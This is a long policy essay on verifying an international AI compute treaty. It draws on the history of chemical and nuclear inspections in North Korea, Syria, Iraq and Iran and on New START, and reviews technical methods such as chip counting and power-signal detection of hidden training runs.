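European governments have made inspections ordinary. During the Cold War they began to exchange information about their armies' activities to reduce the fear of a surprise attack. Under an agreement reached in Stockholm in 1986, a government could request an inspection only if it doubted that another was keeping its promises, and it had to give reasons. Asada observes that the version adopted in Vienna in 1994 dropped both conditions, probably because requests had become routine. The inspections were close to challenge inspections at first, but with repeated use a request no longer seemed like an accusation.

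The comparison makes the idea look slightly better than it is. These inspections dealt with military activities such as exercises, which happen largely outdoors, and a visitor learns less from an exercise than from a weapons laboratory. The European documents were also political commitments that governments could revise fairly easily, whereas changing the chemical convention's rules on requests would require a formal amendment.

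Britain and South Africa have both proposed chemical weapons inspections that would not imply an accusation. In 1989 Britain proposed "ad hoc" inspections of civil and military sites, which any member could start without alleging a violation. Developing countries thought these were too much like challenge inspections and did not want more inspectors in their factories. In 2000 South Africa suggested a purely technical visit, somewhere between a routine inspection and a challenge. Nuclear inspectors already have a similar power under an agreement that the IAEA drew up in 1997, which lets them visit places in a country to resolve a question or an inconsistency without suggesting that the country has cheated. Asada's own proposal needs no new agreement. One country could request a challenge inspection of a friendly country over a technical question, simply to set a precedent.

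An AI treaty could adopt the European practice from the start. Suppose the home country and its rival each have 40 protected halls, and each gets four inspections a year in the other's halls without having to give a reason. Any inspection not used by December expires. If the rival chose at random, a particular hall would have only a 10% chance of a visit in any year. But if an informant told the rival about the defence hall, it could inspect that hall next, and the home country would not know whether the rival had chosen it out of suspicion or because its turn had come.

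Several of the reasons for not requesting an inspection would no longer apply if two rival countries inspected each other four times a year without having to explain their choice of site. Each would reveal less about its sources. Retaliation would be much less of a threat, because both countries would already be inspecting each other regularly. An inspection that found nothing would not clear a country of an accusation, because no accusation would have been made.

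It would be difficult to get governments to agree to four guaranteed inspections a year of their most secret halls. This would be a larger concession than they made in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows an unlimited number of challenge inspections but under which no state has requested one. Governments may have accepted that sweeping right of inspection partly because they doubted that anyone would use it.

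### Which reasons would apply to data centres

Most of the reasons for silence would carry over to AI, but not equally.

| Reason not to ask | Likely strength for data centres | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing intelligence | Weaker at declared sites, unchanged at hidden ones | A gap in the shared chip records can justify a request |
| Retaliation | Stronger | The two most important parties both have many defence sites |
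| An empty result | Stronger | Operators can delete files, while some chemical traces last for years |
| A protective ally | Depends on the voting rule | Allies matter much more if a council has to approve the inspection |
| Consultation first | Avoidable | Negotiators can set a deadline for talks |
| Easier substitutes | At least as strong | Governments can ask for power data or logs instead of entry |

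The risk that an inspection will find nothing deserves the most attention. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the defence hall carried out a forbidden run. If inspectors would find evidence of a real run only half the time, a clean report should reduce the rival's estimate from 50% to 33%, which leaves considerable doubt. But the home country will announce that inspectors have cleared it, and other governments may believe it. A rival that foresees this has good reason not to ask. If inspectors could detect nine runs out of ten, a clean report would reduce the estimate to 9%, and the rival might be glad to have the answer. Better inspection methods would therefore encourage requests and make each one more useful.

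Both states may be better off with a substitute for inspection, such as the home country handing over sealed logs whenever its rival asks an awkward question. Syria's experience suggests that the parties should agree on the rules for such substitutes before anyone is under suspicion. Otherwise the home country will offer only the logs it doesn't mind showing, and its rival will have to accept those or make a formal accusation.

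### Deterrence or paralysis

The lack of requests could mean that the treaty deters every violation or that no state dares to use it. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many serious suspicions arose and what became of them. If the treaty deters violations, suspicions should be rare and governments should usually be able to resolve them. If states are afraid to use it, the same accusations should keep coming back, and violations should come to light through wars, defectors or changes of government. The chemical weapons record contains some evidence for both explanations. India and South Korea admitted to their stockpiles, while Syria kept weapons until its government fell.

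Most suspicions about undeclared chemical weapons sites stay inside intelligence agencies, so nobody can count them properly. An AI treaty's secretariat, by contrast, would notice some of the gaps between chip inventories and usage records without help from any government, and it could publish the number found and the number explained each year. If it found 40 gaps and the parties explained 38 of them within a month, the absence of inspection requests would be good news. If 25 were still unexplained a year later and nobody had requested an inspection, the right to inspect would have stopped working.

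Syria may also provide some direct evidence of whether the threat of a challenge inspection restrains a state. Its new government is working with the OPCW, and people who ran Assad's chemical weapons programme may still be there to interview. Those interviews, and any surviving papers, could show whether anyone in the programme ever moved a bomb, closed a workshop or cancelled a plan because a foreign government might request an inspection. If the subject never came up in eleven years, it would be difficult to argue that the threat did much to restrain them.

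## What happened when states said a suspected site was military

Nuclear inspectors have already argued with states over whether they can inspect suspected sites said to be military, a dispute chemical inspectors have so far avoided. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets it demand a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits and can reach places a state has not declared. The agency makes the demand in its own name, so no government has to accuse another. It has almost never used this power. Crail, in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, counted two cases by 2011. The first was in Romania in 1992, at the Romanian government's own request, and the second was in North Korea, which refused the inspection in 1993.

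North Korea said that the sites the agency wanted to inspect were military. Syria later said the same about a building that Israel had bombed, and Iraq and Iran also restricted inspectors' access to sites they considered sensitive. Each time, someone had to decide whether that justified keeping inspectors out.

### North Korea's two waste sites

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. It admitted separating about 100 grams of plutonium, and said it had done so in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. Albright (1994) notes in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that 100 grams is too little for even a crude bomb.

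Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from separating it. If North Korea's account was true, the two should have matched. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council that they were "like two gloves which don't match", according to the IAEA's published text of his briefing (1993). The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste the inspectors had not seen. The samples also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times rather than once, but inspectors could not tell from them whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

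The agency decided to look for the waste left by separating plutonium. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, while separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. The *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* reported that American agencies' estimates of the hidden plutonium ranged from 6 to 9 kilograms, which could have left 1,200 to 1,800 cubic metres of waste.

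For a training run, the nearest equivalent to nuclear waste is the electricity it uses. Nuclear waste can still be evidence against a state decades later, but the only trace of electricity use is the meter readings, so an AI treaty would have to require states to keep those readings before anyone became suspicious.

Two places at Yongbyon interested the agency. Officials had visited one in September 1992 and seen a single-storey building containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. The other was an outdoor site with a layout like that of a nuclear waste store inspectors already knew near Baghdad. North Korea was covering the second Yongbyon site with earth, and had removed the road and planted trees and shrubs. On the same September trip, officials visited another suspected site, found nothing nuclear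 and dropped the matter. By allowing that short visit, North Korea removed a suspicion that it could hardly have removed with a letter.

North Korea objected to further visits on two grounds, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). It said that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme, and that the agency had learned about them from another country.

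Blix answered that the agency had no interest in military matters and only wanted to know what was under the building's floor. But being military could not exempt a site if inspectors had reason to think it was relevant to the agreement. As for the foreign intelligence, the agency's own samples had raised the doubts, so it could not ignore pictures that might explain them. This is a much stronger position than relying on intelligence alone, because the inspectors knew from their own work that something was wrong before the pictures suggested where to look.

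### The board overrules the claim

At the end of November 1992 the agency first asked to see the two sites under an earlier North Korean invitation, because it thought this would be less dramatic than a special inspection. The North Koreans replied that taking samples would not be "normal" on such a visit, but they did not refuse outright. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection.

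Under the safeguards agreement, inspectors need the state's consent to enter places not already listed, but the agency's board of 35 member states can demand access that it considers "essential and urgent". Blix's staff showed the board the satellite pictures in a closed session. On 25 February the board made the demand without a vote.

A council of governments overruled a state's claim that a site was military, on the advice of technical staff who had their own evidence. Blix's reasoning would suit an AI treaty too. He argued that a state could not keep inspectors out by calling a site military when there was prima facie evidence of the site's relevance, though he did not claim that inspectors could go anywhere. For the defence hall, a gap of 30,000 chips between the inventory and the usage records might well count as such evidence.

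The board could settle the legal question but could not get inspectors into the building. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. A week later Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting its military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples. North Korea would not discuss a special inspection on any terms. On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

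This time the board did vote. Whitaker (1993) reports in *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* that China and Libya voted against the resolution, while India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained.

In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, and in March 1994 it called on the country to let the inspectors finish their work. The inspectors still did not get in. According to an IAEA history of the dispute, North Korea hurriedly removed the reactor's fuel in May 1994, in a way that kept the agency from establishing how long the fuel had been there. That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme, under the agency's supervision, in return for new power reactors.

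The deal postponed the argument over the two sites. North Korea did not have to satisfy the inspectors about its past until it was due to receive the main nuclear parts for the first new reactor. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that North Korea used this delay to resist monitoring of its liquid waste tanks, saying that the tanks concerned its 1992 declaration, which could wait. The IAEA estimated in 2000 that checking the declaration would take three to four years, but North Korea would not discuss a programme of work. In December 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium and the promised oil deliveries stopped, North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors.

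American negotiators could fairly reply that the freeze kept the known plutonium plants idle for eight years, which the board's resolutions had not done. In exchange, they accepted a delay in finding out about past activity. That may be a reasonable trade when the evidence lasts, but it would be a poor one for an AI treaty if operators could delete the logs in the meantime.

The agency never verified the declaration. The waste site was still buried in March 2023, when 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) described new digging there that could make any later investigation harder. In April 2026 the agency's current head, Rafael Grossi, put North Korea's capacity at "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026). ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that the agency has since identified a second uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room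 for up to 28 sets of centrifuges.

### Syria's destroyed building

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert, and later said it was a nuclear reactor nearing completion. Syria cleared and levelled the site within seven weeks. Crail reports that the United States first briefed the IAEA in April 2008. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA regretted that nobody had told it in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

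Syria said the building was a military installation with no nuclear purpose, and later said it was related to missiles. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, then refused to let them return. It also kept them away from three other places that the agency had heard were connected to the site.

Syria argued that because the suspected sites were military and non-nuclear, its safeguards agreement did not oblige it to provide anything more. The argument was circular, since the inspectors wanted access to find out whether the sites were non-nuclear. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010) records that the agency told Syria its right of access had no exception for military sites, and repeatedly offered managed access. Syria did not take up the offer. By then some of the evidence had deteriorated or disappeared.

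The inspectors had to judge a destroyed building from one visit and overhead images. Commercial satellite images showed that the building was about the same size as the reactor at Yongbyon. Images from two governments, taken soon after the bombing, showed the remains of what looked like a reactor's shielding and a pond for spent fuel. The agency also bought a radar image, which was consistent with the governments' images as far as its resolution allowed.

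The most telling evidence was the site's water system. Before the bombing, pipes ran from the river to the building and back, and the pumps could move enough water to cool a 25-megawatt reactor. A building used for missiles would not have needed that much water. Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian treatment plant about five kilometres away, but it connected them to that plant only after the bombing.

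Samples from the 2008 visit contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely given the particles' shape and where they had landed. The samples also contained graphite, which this type of reactor uses, but the graphite particles were too small to test for the necessary purity. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

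The inspectors disproved Syria's explanation more firmly than they proved their own, and inspectors could test a state's explanation for a data centre in the same way. If the home country said that the defence hall was only storing spare chips, inspectors could use its electricity bill to disprove that without seeing what the chips were computing. But if it said that the hall was running an existing model for military analysts, power readings would be much less conclusive, because that work also uses a lot of electricity.

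### Seventeen votes

On 9 June 2011 the board found Syria in breach and reported it to the Security Council by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and one member absent. Russia and China voted against. The 17 votes were one short of a majority of the whole board, so the resolution passed only because abstentions did not count. If the board had needed the same proportion of its members as the nuclear test ban treaty requires to approve an inspection, the threshold would have been 21 votes and the resolution would have failed.

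In Crail's account, few of the doubtful governments defended Syria. Some thought "very likely" was not certain enough and disliked the agency's use of other countries' intelligence. Russia said that a site that no longer existed could not threaten international peace, and one diplomat said that if there had been a threat, the Israelis had destroyed it. Some members were also uneasy about acting while Western governments were pressing Syria over its violent response to protests.

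The agency never requested a special inspection in Syria. Olli Heinonen, who led its investigation there until August 2010, said that requesting one would have been "a logical step" and would have made the case clearer. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, thought that if Syria had refused one, the referral would have had much more substance.

This criticism seems right. The IAEA resolution *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) found Syria in breach for failing to declare the reactor, so governments that doubted there had been a reactor had grounds to abstain. If Syria had refused a special inspection that the board had declared urgent, they could have voted on the simple fact of that refusal, as they did with North Korea. They might still have split for political reasons, and another refusal without serious consequences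 would have made the inspection power look even weaker, though three years of polite requests did not strengthen it either.

### What Syria had hidden

*Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) notes that Bashar al-Assad let an agency team back into Syria in 2024, before his overthrow that December. Samples from one of the three connected places contained processed uranium, some of it consistent with an early stage of fuel production (Arms Control Today, 2025). In June 2025 the new government promised unrestricted access.

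On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the agency about a site that Syria had never declared. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the inspectors who went there in August had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it already in fuel rods. Excavation at Dair Alzour meanwhile uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor. *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) adds that one connected site had been used for converting uranium or making fuel, and another was for storing construction materials and, eventually, separating plutonium. Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other sites, but the agency was still awaiting sample results from them (Al-Monitor,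 2026).

News reports differ slightly on how certain the IAEA now is about the building. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, wrote on 1 September that the agency had confirmed a reactor under construction. Eight days later, Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, used the older wording, "very likely". Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, expressed no doubt on behalf of the British government, telling the board that "we now know" Assad's government had built a reactor. The inspectors' 2011 judgement has held up very well, given how little they were allowed to see.

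After Israel's strike, 73 tonnes of uranium stayed outside any inspection for nearly 19 years. The air force had destroyed the building it knew about, but nobody checked what had been meant to go inside. The uranium was not directly usable in a weapon, and Syria could not have turned it into plutonium without a reactor, so the governments that thought Israel had removed the danger were only partly right.

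Managed access in 2008 might not have found the uranium either, because the store was not on the agency's list. But the fuel plant was on the list, and inspectors who found it would presumably have asked where its fuel had gone. A visit to the defence hall might likewise find no training run but reveal a network cable leading to another building. Inspectors could not follow that cable if the inspection agreement covered only the named hall.

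On 9 September 2026 the board closed the case by consensus. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear* (2026) reports that delegates applauded. Two questions remain open. Britain wants to know where the uranium came from, and Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate North Korea's alleged part in the project (Al-Monitor, 2026).

### Iraq and Iran

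Iraq had less freedom to refuse than either country. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to accept "unconditionally" the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq still kept inspectors away from sites it called sensitive or presidential, partly out of fear for Saddam Hussein's safety, and between 1996 and 1998 it negotiated special terms of access to those sites with the UN.

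Sellström, a chief inspector in Iraq from 1994, recalls in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that condemnation, sanctions and occasional air strikes worked up to a point. Iraq's first account of its weapons ran to three pages, and its final one to more than ten thousand. But the inspectors could never guarantee that nothing was left, because even a handful of missiles filled with nerve agent or anthrax would have mattered militarily, and a country can hide that many almost anywhere.

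Inspectors under an AI treaty would face the same impossible task if they had to show that the inspected country had no forbidden model anywhere, rather than that one data hall had not been used for a large training run.

Sellström also says that most of the intelligence behind the suspicions came from Western governments. He thinks the intelligence agencies lost their objectivity because those governments wanted to overthrow Saddam. The agencies supplied the inspectors with "never-ending stories of non-compliance". After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found none of the weapons, and an official US commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence had been "dead wrong". Sellström was an inspector and not a neutral historian, but the commission supports him on this point.

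Syria said its site was military to hide a reactor, and North Korea very probably did the same to hide undeclared plutonium. Iraq also restricted access to sensitive sites, but it had largely stopped its weapons work by 1996. A council that treated every such claim as proof that a state was hiding banned work would have been badly wrong about Iraq.

Iran fits neither pattern neatly. Inspectors got only partial access to the Parchin military complex between 2005 and 2015, much of it late. After the vote on Syria in 2011, the United States asked the IAEA for its "best assessment" of suspected Iranian work on a nuclear warhead, although Iran was not cooperating with that investigation. The 2015 nuclear deal did not extend its close monitoring to military bases like Parchin.

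That bargain did not last, and the latest Iranian dispute concerns sites that inspectors used to visit. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed several of Iran's declared nuclear facilities. Murphy reports that inspectors have not returned to them since. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency no longer knows how much is left and cannot check where it is.

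In both Syria and Iran, an attack damaged a programme and left inspectors knowing less about the material. The draft AI treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would permit military strikes in some circumstances, and these could have the same effect. A rival that bombed the defence hall would probably destroy its chips, but would also destroy the logs that could show whether its operators had broken any rule. The rival would learn nothing about copies of a model that the operators had already moved elsewhere.

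### Why the board united and why it split

The table compares the three disputes in which a government most clearly resisted inspectors by invoking a site's military or political sensitivity.

| | North Korea | Iraq | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the council united? | Yes when it demanded access, no when it found a breach | It condemned Iraq repeatedly | No, 17 to 6 with 11 abstentions |
| Did inspectors have their own evidence? | Samples that contradicted the declaration | Some, alongside partisan intelligence | Samples and observations from one visit |
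| Did the state accept special access terms? | No | Yes | No |
| What did resistance bring? | A referral to the UN, then a deal | Sanctions and air strikes | A referral to the UN |

Good evidence probably helped unite the board over North Korea. The agency could show that two sets of samples it had taken itself contradicted each other, so governments could see the contradiction without having to trust the CIA. In Syria the inspectors had some evidence of their own, but the accusation had begun with other countries' intelligence, and several governments disliked that.

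The kind of decision also seems to have mattered. The board twice backed Blix's requests for access without a vote, but split two weeks later when it had to declare a breach and involve the Security Council. Governments may find it easier to support a request for access than a finding of breach. Two cases cannot establish that, particularly since Syria's allies had political reasons to oppose almost any resolution in 2011. But an AI treaty could use this difference with little downside. Its council would vote on whether inspectors should see the hall, and a refusal by the state would then count as a breach under the treaty's terms, without a second vote.

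Offers to protect military secrets during inspections were worth making but rarely enough to resolve the dispute. North Korea and Syria both turned them down. A government hiding only an ordinary military secret would have had an obvious reason to explore the terms, so the refusals were some evidence of a violation, though not proof, because a frightened government might distrust any terms. Iraq accepted special terms and still failed to convince the United States.

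Enforcement is the weakest part of the record. Neither of the board's referrals gained inspectors any further access. Iraq disclosed more under sanctions and bombing, which can't be used against every country. Syria opened its suspected sites after a new government with no reason to protect Assad's secrets took over, and North Korea has never opened its own.

### Weak states and strong ones

Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea were all far weaker than the United States or China, the two governments most likely to dispute an AI inspection. They also had different obligations, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. It has never obliged Washington or Beijing to accept a special inspection, and their role in these cases was mainly to judge other states' compliance.

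Some of the lessons should still apply, especially the discouraging ones. If the board could not get inspectors into two sites in North Korea, a similar council would be very unlikely to get them into an American or Chinese defence hall against the owner's will. Referring the matter to the Security Council would be pointless, because both countries can veto its decisions. The encouraging results apply less well. Syria's secrets emerged after its government collapsed, and a treaty should not rely on that happening in China or the United States.

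The technical lessons depend less on a country's power. Three methods would work on any state that had agreed to provide the data: comparing records that should match, checking a building's stated purpose against what it consumes, and collecting evidence before making an accusation.

A dispute between two strong states looks more like the end of inspections under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries inspected each other, and a commission of their officials handled disputes by consensus, so it could not rule against either country without that country's agreement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) recount in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that Russia halted inspections in August 2022. By January 2023, when the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty, the commission had not met since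 October 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June.

The comparison is imperfect because Russia did not say that one particular site was too secret to inspect. But the dispute shows how a strong state responds to a refusal when no third party can help. The United States did not need a council's permission to cancel visas, and Russia, which had closed its own bases to inspection, lost access to American ones. This penalty was more immediate than anything the IAEA's board imposed on Syria, but it also left both countries with less information about each other.

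Both governments said they would go on respecting the treaty's numerical limits. Such restraint is more plausible between equals, since either could respond to a breach by building more weapons. North Korea and Syria had no comparable bargain to protect, because they were inspected without getting inspections of their rivals in return. A home country that wanted to keep its access to its rival's data centres might therefore be more willing to compromise over the defence hall than those two governments were.

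The United States still had its satellites after the inspectors left, but two rivals that stopped inspecting each other's data centres would have no substitute as good. The AI treaty would do better to specify a smaller penalty for refusing access to one hall, so that the rival could respond without ending inspections altogether.

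## Whether inspectors can check an AI facility without learning its secrets

A government would have less reason to refuse access if inspectors could do their work without learning what the defence hall was for. It would also matter less who decided the dispute, because wrongly admitting inspectors would do the home country very little harm. Chemical weapons experts have rehearsed managed access in mock inspections, and engineers have more recently begun testing equivalents for AI chips.

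### What Britain learned by inspecting itself

British officials ran trial inspections mainly to find ways of protecting military and intelligence secrets. They decided that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, provided that access was limited and the hosts prepared the site carefully. John Walker of the Foreign Office presented their lessons at the 2002 Washington workshop whose proceedings Tucker edited.

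Much of the advice is about how hosts should behave. If hosts don't know an answer, they should find out rather than guess. Hosts should also be as open as possible where they have nothing to protect, because this makes inspectors more likely to believe them elsewhere. But when hosts seemed too helpful, the inspectors suspected they were being steered. In one exercise, the person playing the requesting state's observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined the observer to a small room for the whole inspection, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information.

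The British conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because "some form of access" includes letting one inspector walk through a laboratory while the others wait at the door. Britain was also inspecting itself, so the hosts had no foreign spies to fear and presumably no banned weapons to hide. At least seven other countries, including India, Pakistan and the United States, have held trials. Tucker considers them constructive but limited, because the teams had only about ten inspectors.

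### Five rooms out of fifteen

At the Washington workshop, 28 experts from eight countries talked through an inspection in which government escorts stop the inspectors at a research laboratory that does confidential official work. The building has 15 rooms, and the escorts offer to open five, which the inspectors must choose at random by room number. The five rooms are empty and dimly lit. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a hallway and asks to see it. The escorts refuse because it was not among the rooms drawn.

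If one of the 15 rooms hid illegal work, the inspectors had a 5 in 15 chance of finding it, or one in three. If three rooms did, their chance of finding at least one was much better. There are 3,003 ways to choose five rooms from 15, and 792 of them miss all three illegal rooms, so the chance is

1 − 792/3,003 ≈ 74%.

Random selection works best for sites like a row of storage bunkers that look the same from outside and serve the same purpose. Inspectors have no reason to prefer one bunker to another, and a stockpile large enough to matter would probably fill several. It works less well in a laboratory, where one room is enough to make a small amount of nerve agent. Experienced inspectors can often guess which room, but random selection prevents them from using that knowledge.

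Some participants therefore thought the inspectors should not have accepted the offer. Several preferred an "informed" selection, in which the team first walks through the whole building with the doors open and then picks five rooms. If the inspectors saw that nine rooms were plainly offices or storerooms, they could examine five of the remaining six, and their chance of finding a single illegal room would rise from 33% to 83%.

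A data centre contains both kinds of space. The racks in the defence hall look alike, so random selection suits them fairly well. The rest of the site, with its control rooms, network equipment and commercial chips, is more like the laboratory. But once inspectors draw a rack's number, the operator can stop the program running on it before they arrive, whereas nobody can empty a bunker in a few minutes. Inspectors would do better to draw from records of past work that the operator can no longer change.

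The workshop's general conclusion was that people wrongly treat managed access as a solution to the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Only the inspected state asks for it, and it offers "few if any benefits to the inspection team". This correction is useful but slightly too harsh, because a state that could not protect any secrets would often refuse to let inspectors in.

The participants complained more specifically about the "blinding" software that chemical inspectors run on their analysers to protect trade secrets. The software has five levels. At the highest, the machine reports only whether a sample contains a banned chemical. The chemist cannot see which chemical it found, how good the match was, or even whether the machine is working. In nuclear arms control, a device that measures something secret and displays only an agreed answer is called an "information barrier". Most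 proposals for checking classified AI sites depend on some version of this idea, so the same complaint applies to them.

### Proving that something is absent

In March 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a mock nuclear inspection at a former military site in Menzingen, Switzerland. According to UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), the exercise assumed an agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites linked to certain military bases. The inspectors had to confirm that the weapons were gone. Escorted by the host team, they took radiation readings of selected items. In *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues describe using neutrons and gamma rays to show that these items were not nuclear. UNIDIR considered the approach viable.

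Secrets are easier to protect when inspectors only have to confirm that something is absent. An object that is not a warhead has no warhead design to expose, so an honest host reveals little by letting inspectors measure it. Similarly, inspectors in the defence hall could try to confirm only that nobody had carried out a large undeclared training run, without learning what the chips had been used for.

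The comparison makes the AI problem look easier than it is, because Menzingen was no longer an active military site. A defence data hall that complied with the treaty would still be full of chips doing secret work, and any measurement good enough to rule out a training run might also reveal something about that work.

### What inspectors could measure in the hall

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only a minority would have anyone re-run the operator's declared work. Inspectors who just walk around a facility will see racks, cables and cooling pipes. They need at least one of the other checks in the table to learn what the chips have done.

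| Check | What it shows | What it could give away | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much work the hall could do | The ministry's computing capacity | Usable now |
| Power use of each chip | Whether the chip is training a model or running one | Possibly the model's design | Tests on single chips |
| Power use of the building | Signs of a large training run | When the hall is busy | Simulation |
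| Fingerprints of network traffic | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Its timing and volume | Designs and early pilots |
| Re-running samples of past work | Whether the chips did what the operator declared | Only the agreed answer, if the equipment is sound | Early pilots |

Counting chips is the easiest check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. In the defence hall, a count would reveal little that is secret, because the treaty's inventory already lists 30,000 chips there. It would not show what the chips were doing, but the other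 checks depend on it, because meters on those 30,000 chips would miss another 5,000 in the basement.

Inspectors who can check the cables could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of a set size, such as 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. At the rate assumed for the hall, a group of 128 chips would take about 62 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues include such limits among the methods in their draft treaty.

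This may be the best option for a hall that only runs finished models. Nobody has to see the ministry's code or data, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to need only minor changes to existing technology. It would not suit a ministry that wanted to train its own models, even with permission. It would also become less reliable as engineers got better at training over slow connections, a trend Scher and Thiergart regard as one of the main difficulties for verification generally.

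### Listening to the power supply

Training leaves a pattern in a chip's electricity use. The chip repeatedly processes data, calculates how the model should change, and then updates the model. Its power use dips briefly during each update. A chip running a finished model makes no updates, so its power use doesn't show these dips.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software could distinguish training, running a model and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against a detector that had learned from the others. The detector caught at least 99% of the recordings for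 three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, until an extra rule raised this to at least 98%.

The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the defence hall, they would stretch a 96-day run to between 134 and 314 days, giving inspectors more time to notice it.

A cheaper approach uses the sensors already built into the chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested this on 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, and on other kinds of work. Kimpson, whose own experiment follows, reports that the method reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip but caught only 43% of one kind of disguised training. The bigger problem is that the operator's software reports the readings, so a government that wanted to cheat could invent them or replay readings from a day when it was complying.

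In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a method that looks better suited to a classified site. Inspectors record what the permitted work looks like and then watch for anything different, so they do not have to anticipate every disguise. On one chip, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

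That result depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out one kind of permitted work, the monitor raised the alarm almost constantly, which made the mistake obvious. When the recording included prohibited training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording. In the defence hall, they would then know for a while what the chips were running, which is what the ministry wants to hide. If the ministry recorded harmless sample jobs instead, its real work might not match them and would set off the alarm.

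At the false alarm rate Kimpson found, 30,000 chips with separate monitors would also produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore an alarm unless thousands of chips raised it together, because a run large enough to break the treaty would use thousands of chips for months. But nobody has tested whether false alarms on neighbouring chips happen independently, and a routine software update might trigger alarms across the whole hall at once.

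The same signals can be useful to a spy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which similar physical measurements revealed a model's structure, its internal values and text that users had typed. However, their own detector worked nearly as well with only one in 256 of the measurements, so negotiators could require a slow sensor that stayed inside the hall and sent out only an alarm. It would be sensible for the ministry's own specialists to attack that sensor first, since a reading too coarse to reveal a user's text might still reveal a model's size.

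Measuring the whole building's power from outside would avoid most of these problems. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a way to detect the rhythm of a large training run in a data centre's total electricity use. It tests the method on power traces generated by a mathematical model, so the results apply to real data centres if they behave like the model. In any case, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that tamper-detecting meters for power and network use cannot verify the content of a computation.

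### Fingerprints and sealed rooms

To check the content, inspectors need evidence that the operator cannot alter later. One option is a "hash" of each piece of data, a short code computed from that data. Even a slight change to the data gives a different hash, and it is practically impossible to reconstruct ordinary data from a good hash. The home country could give its rival a hash today, keep the data secret, and prove months later that the data had not changed.

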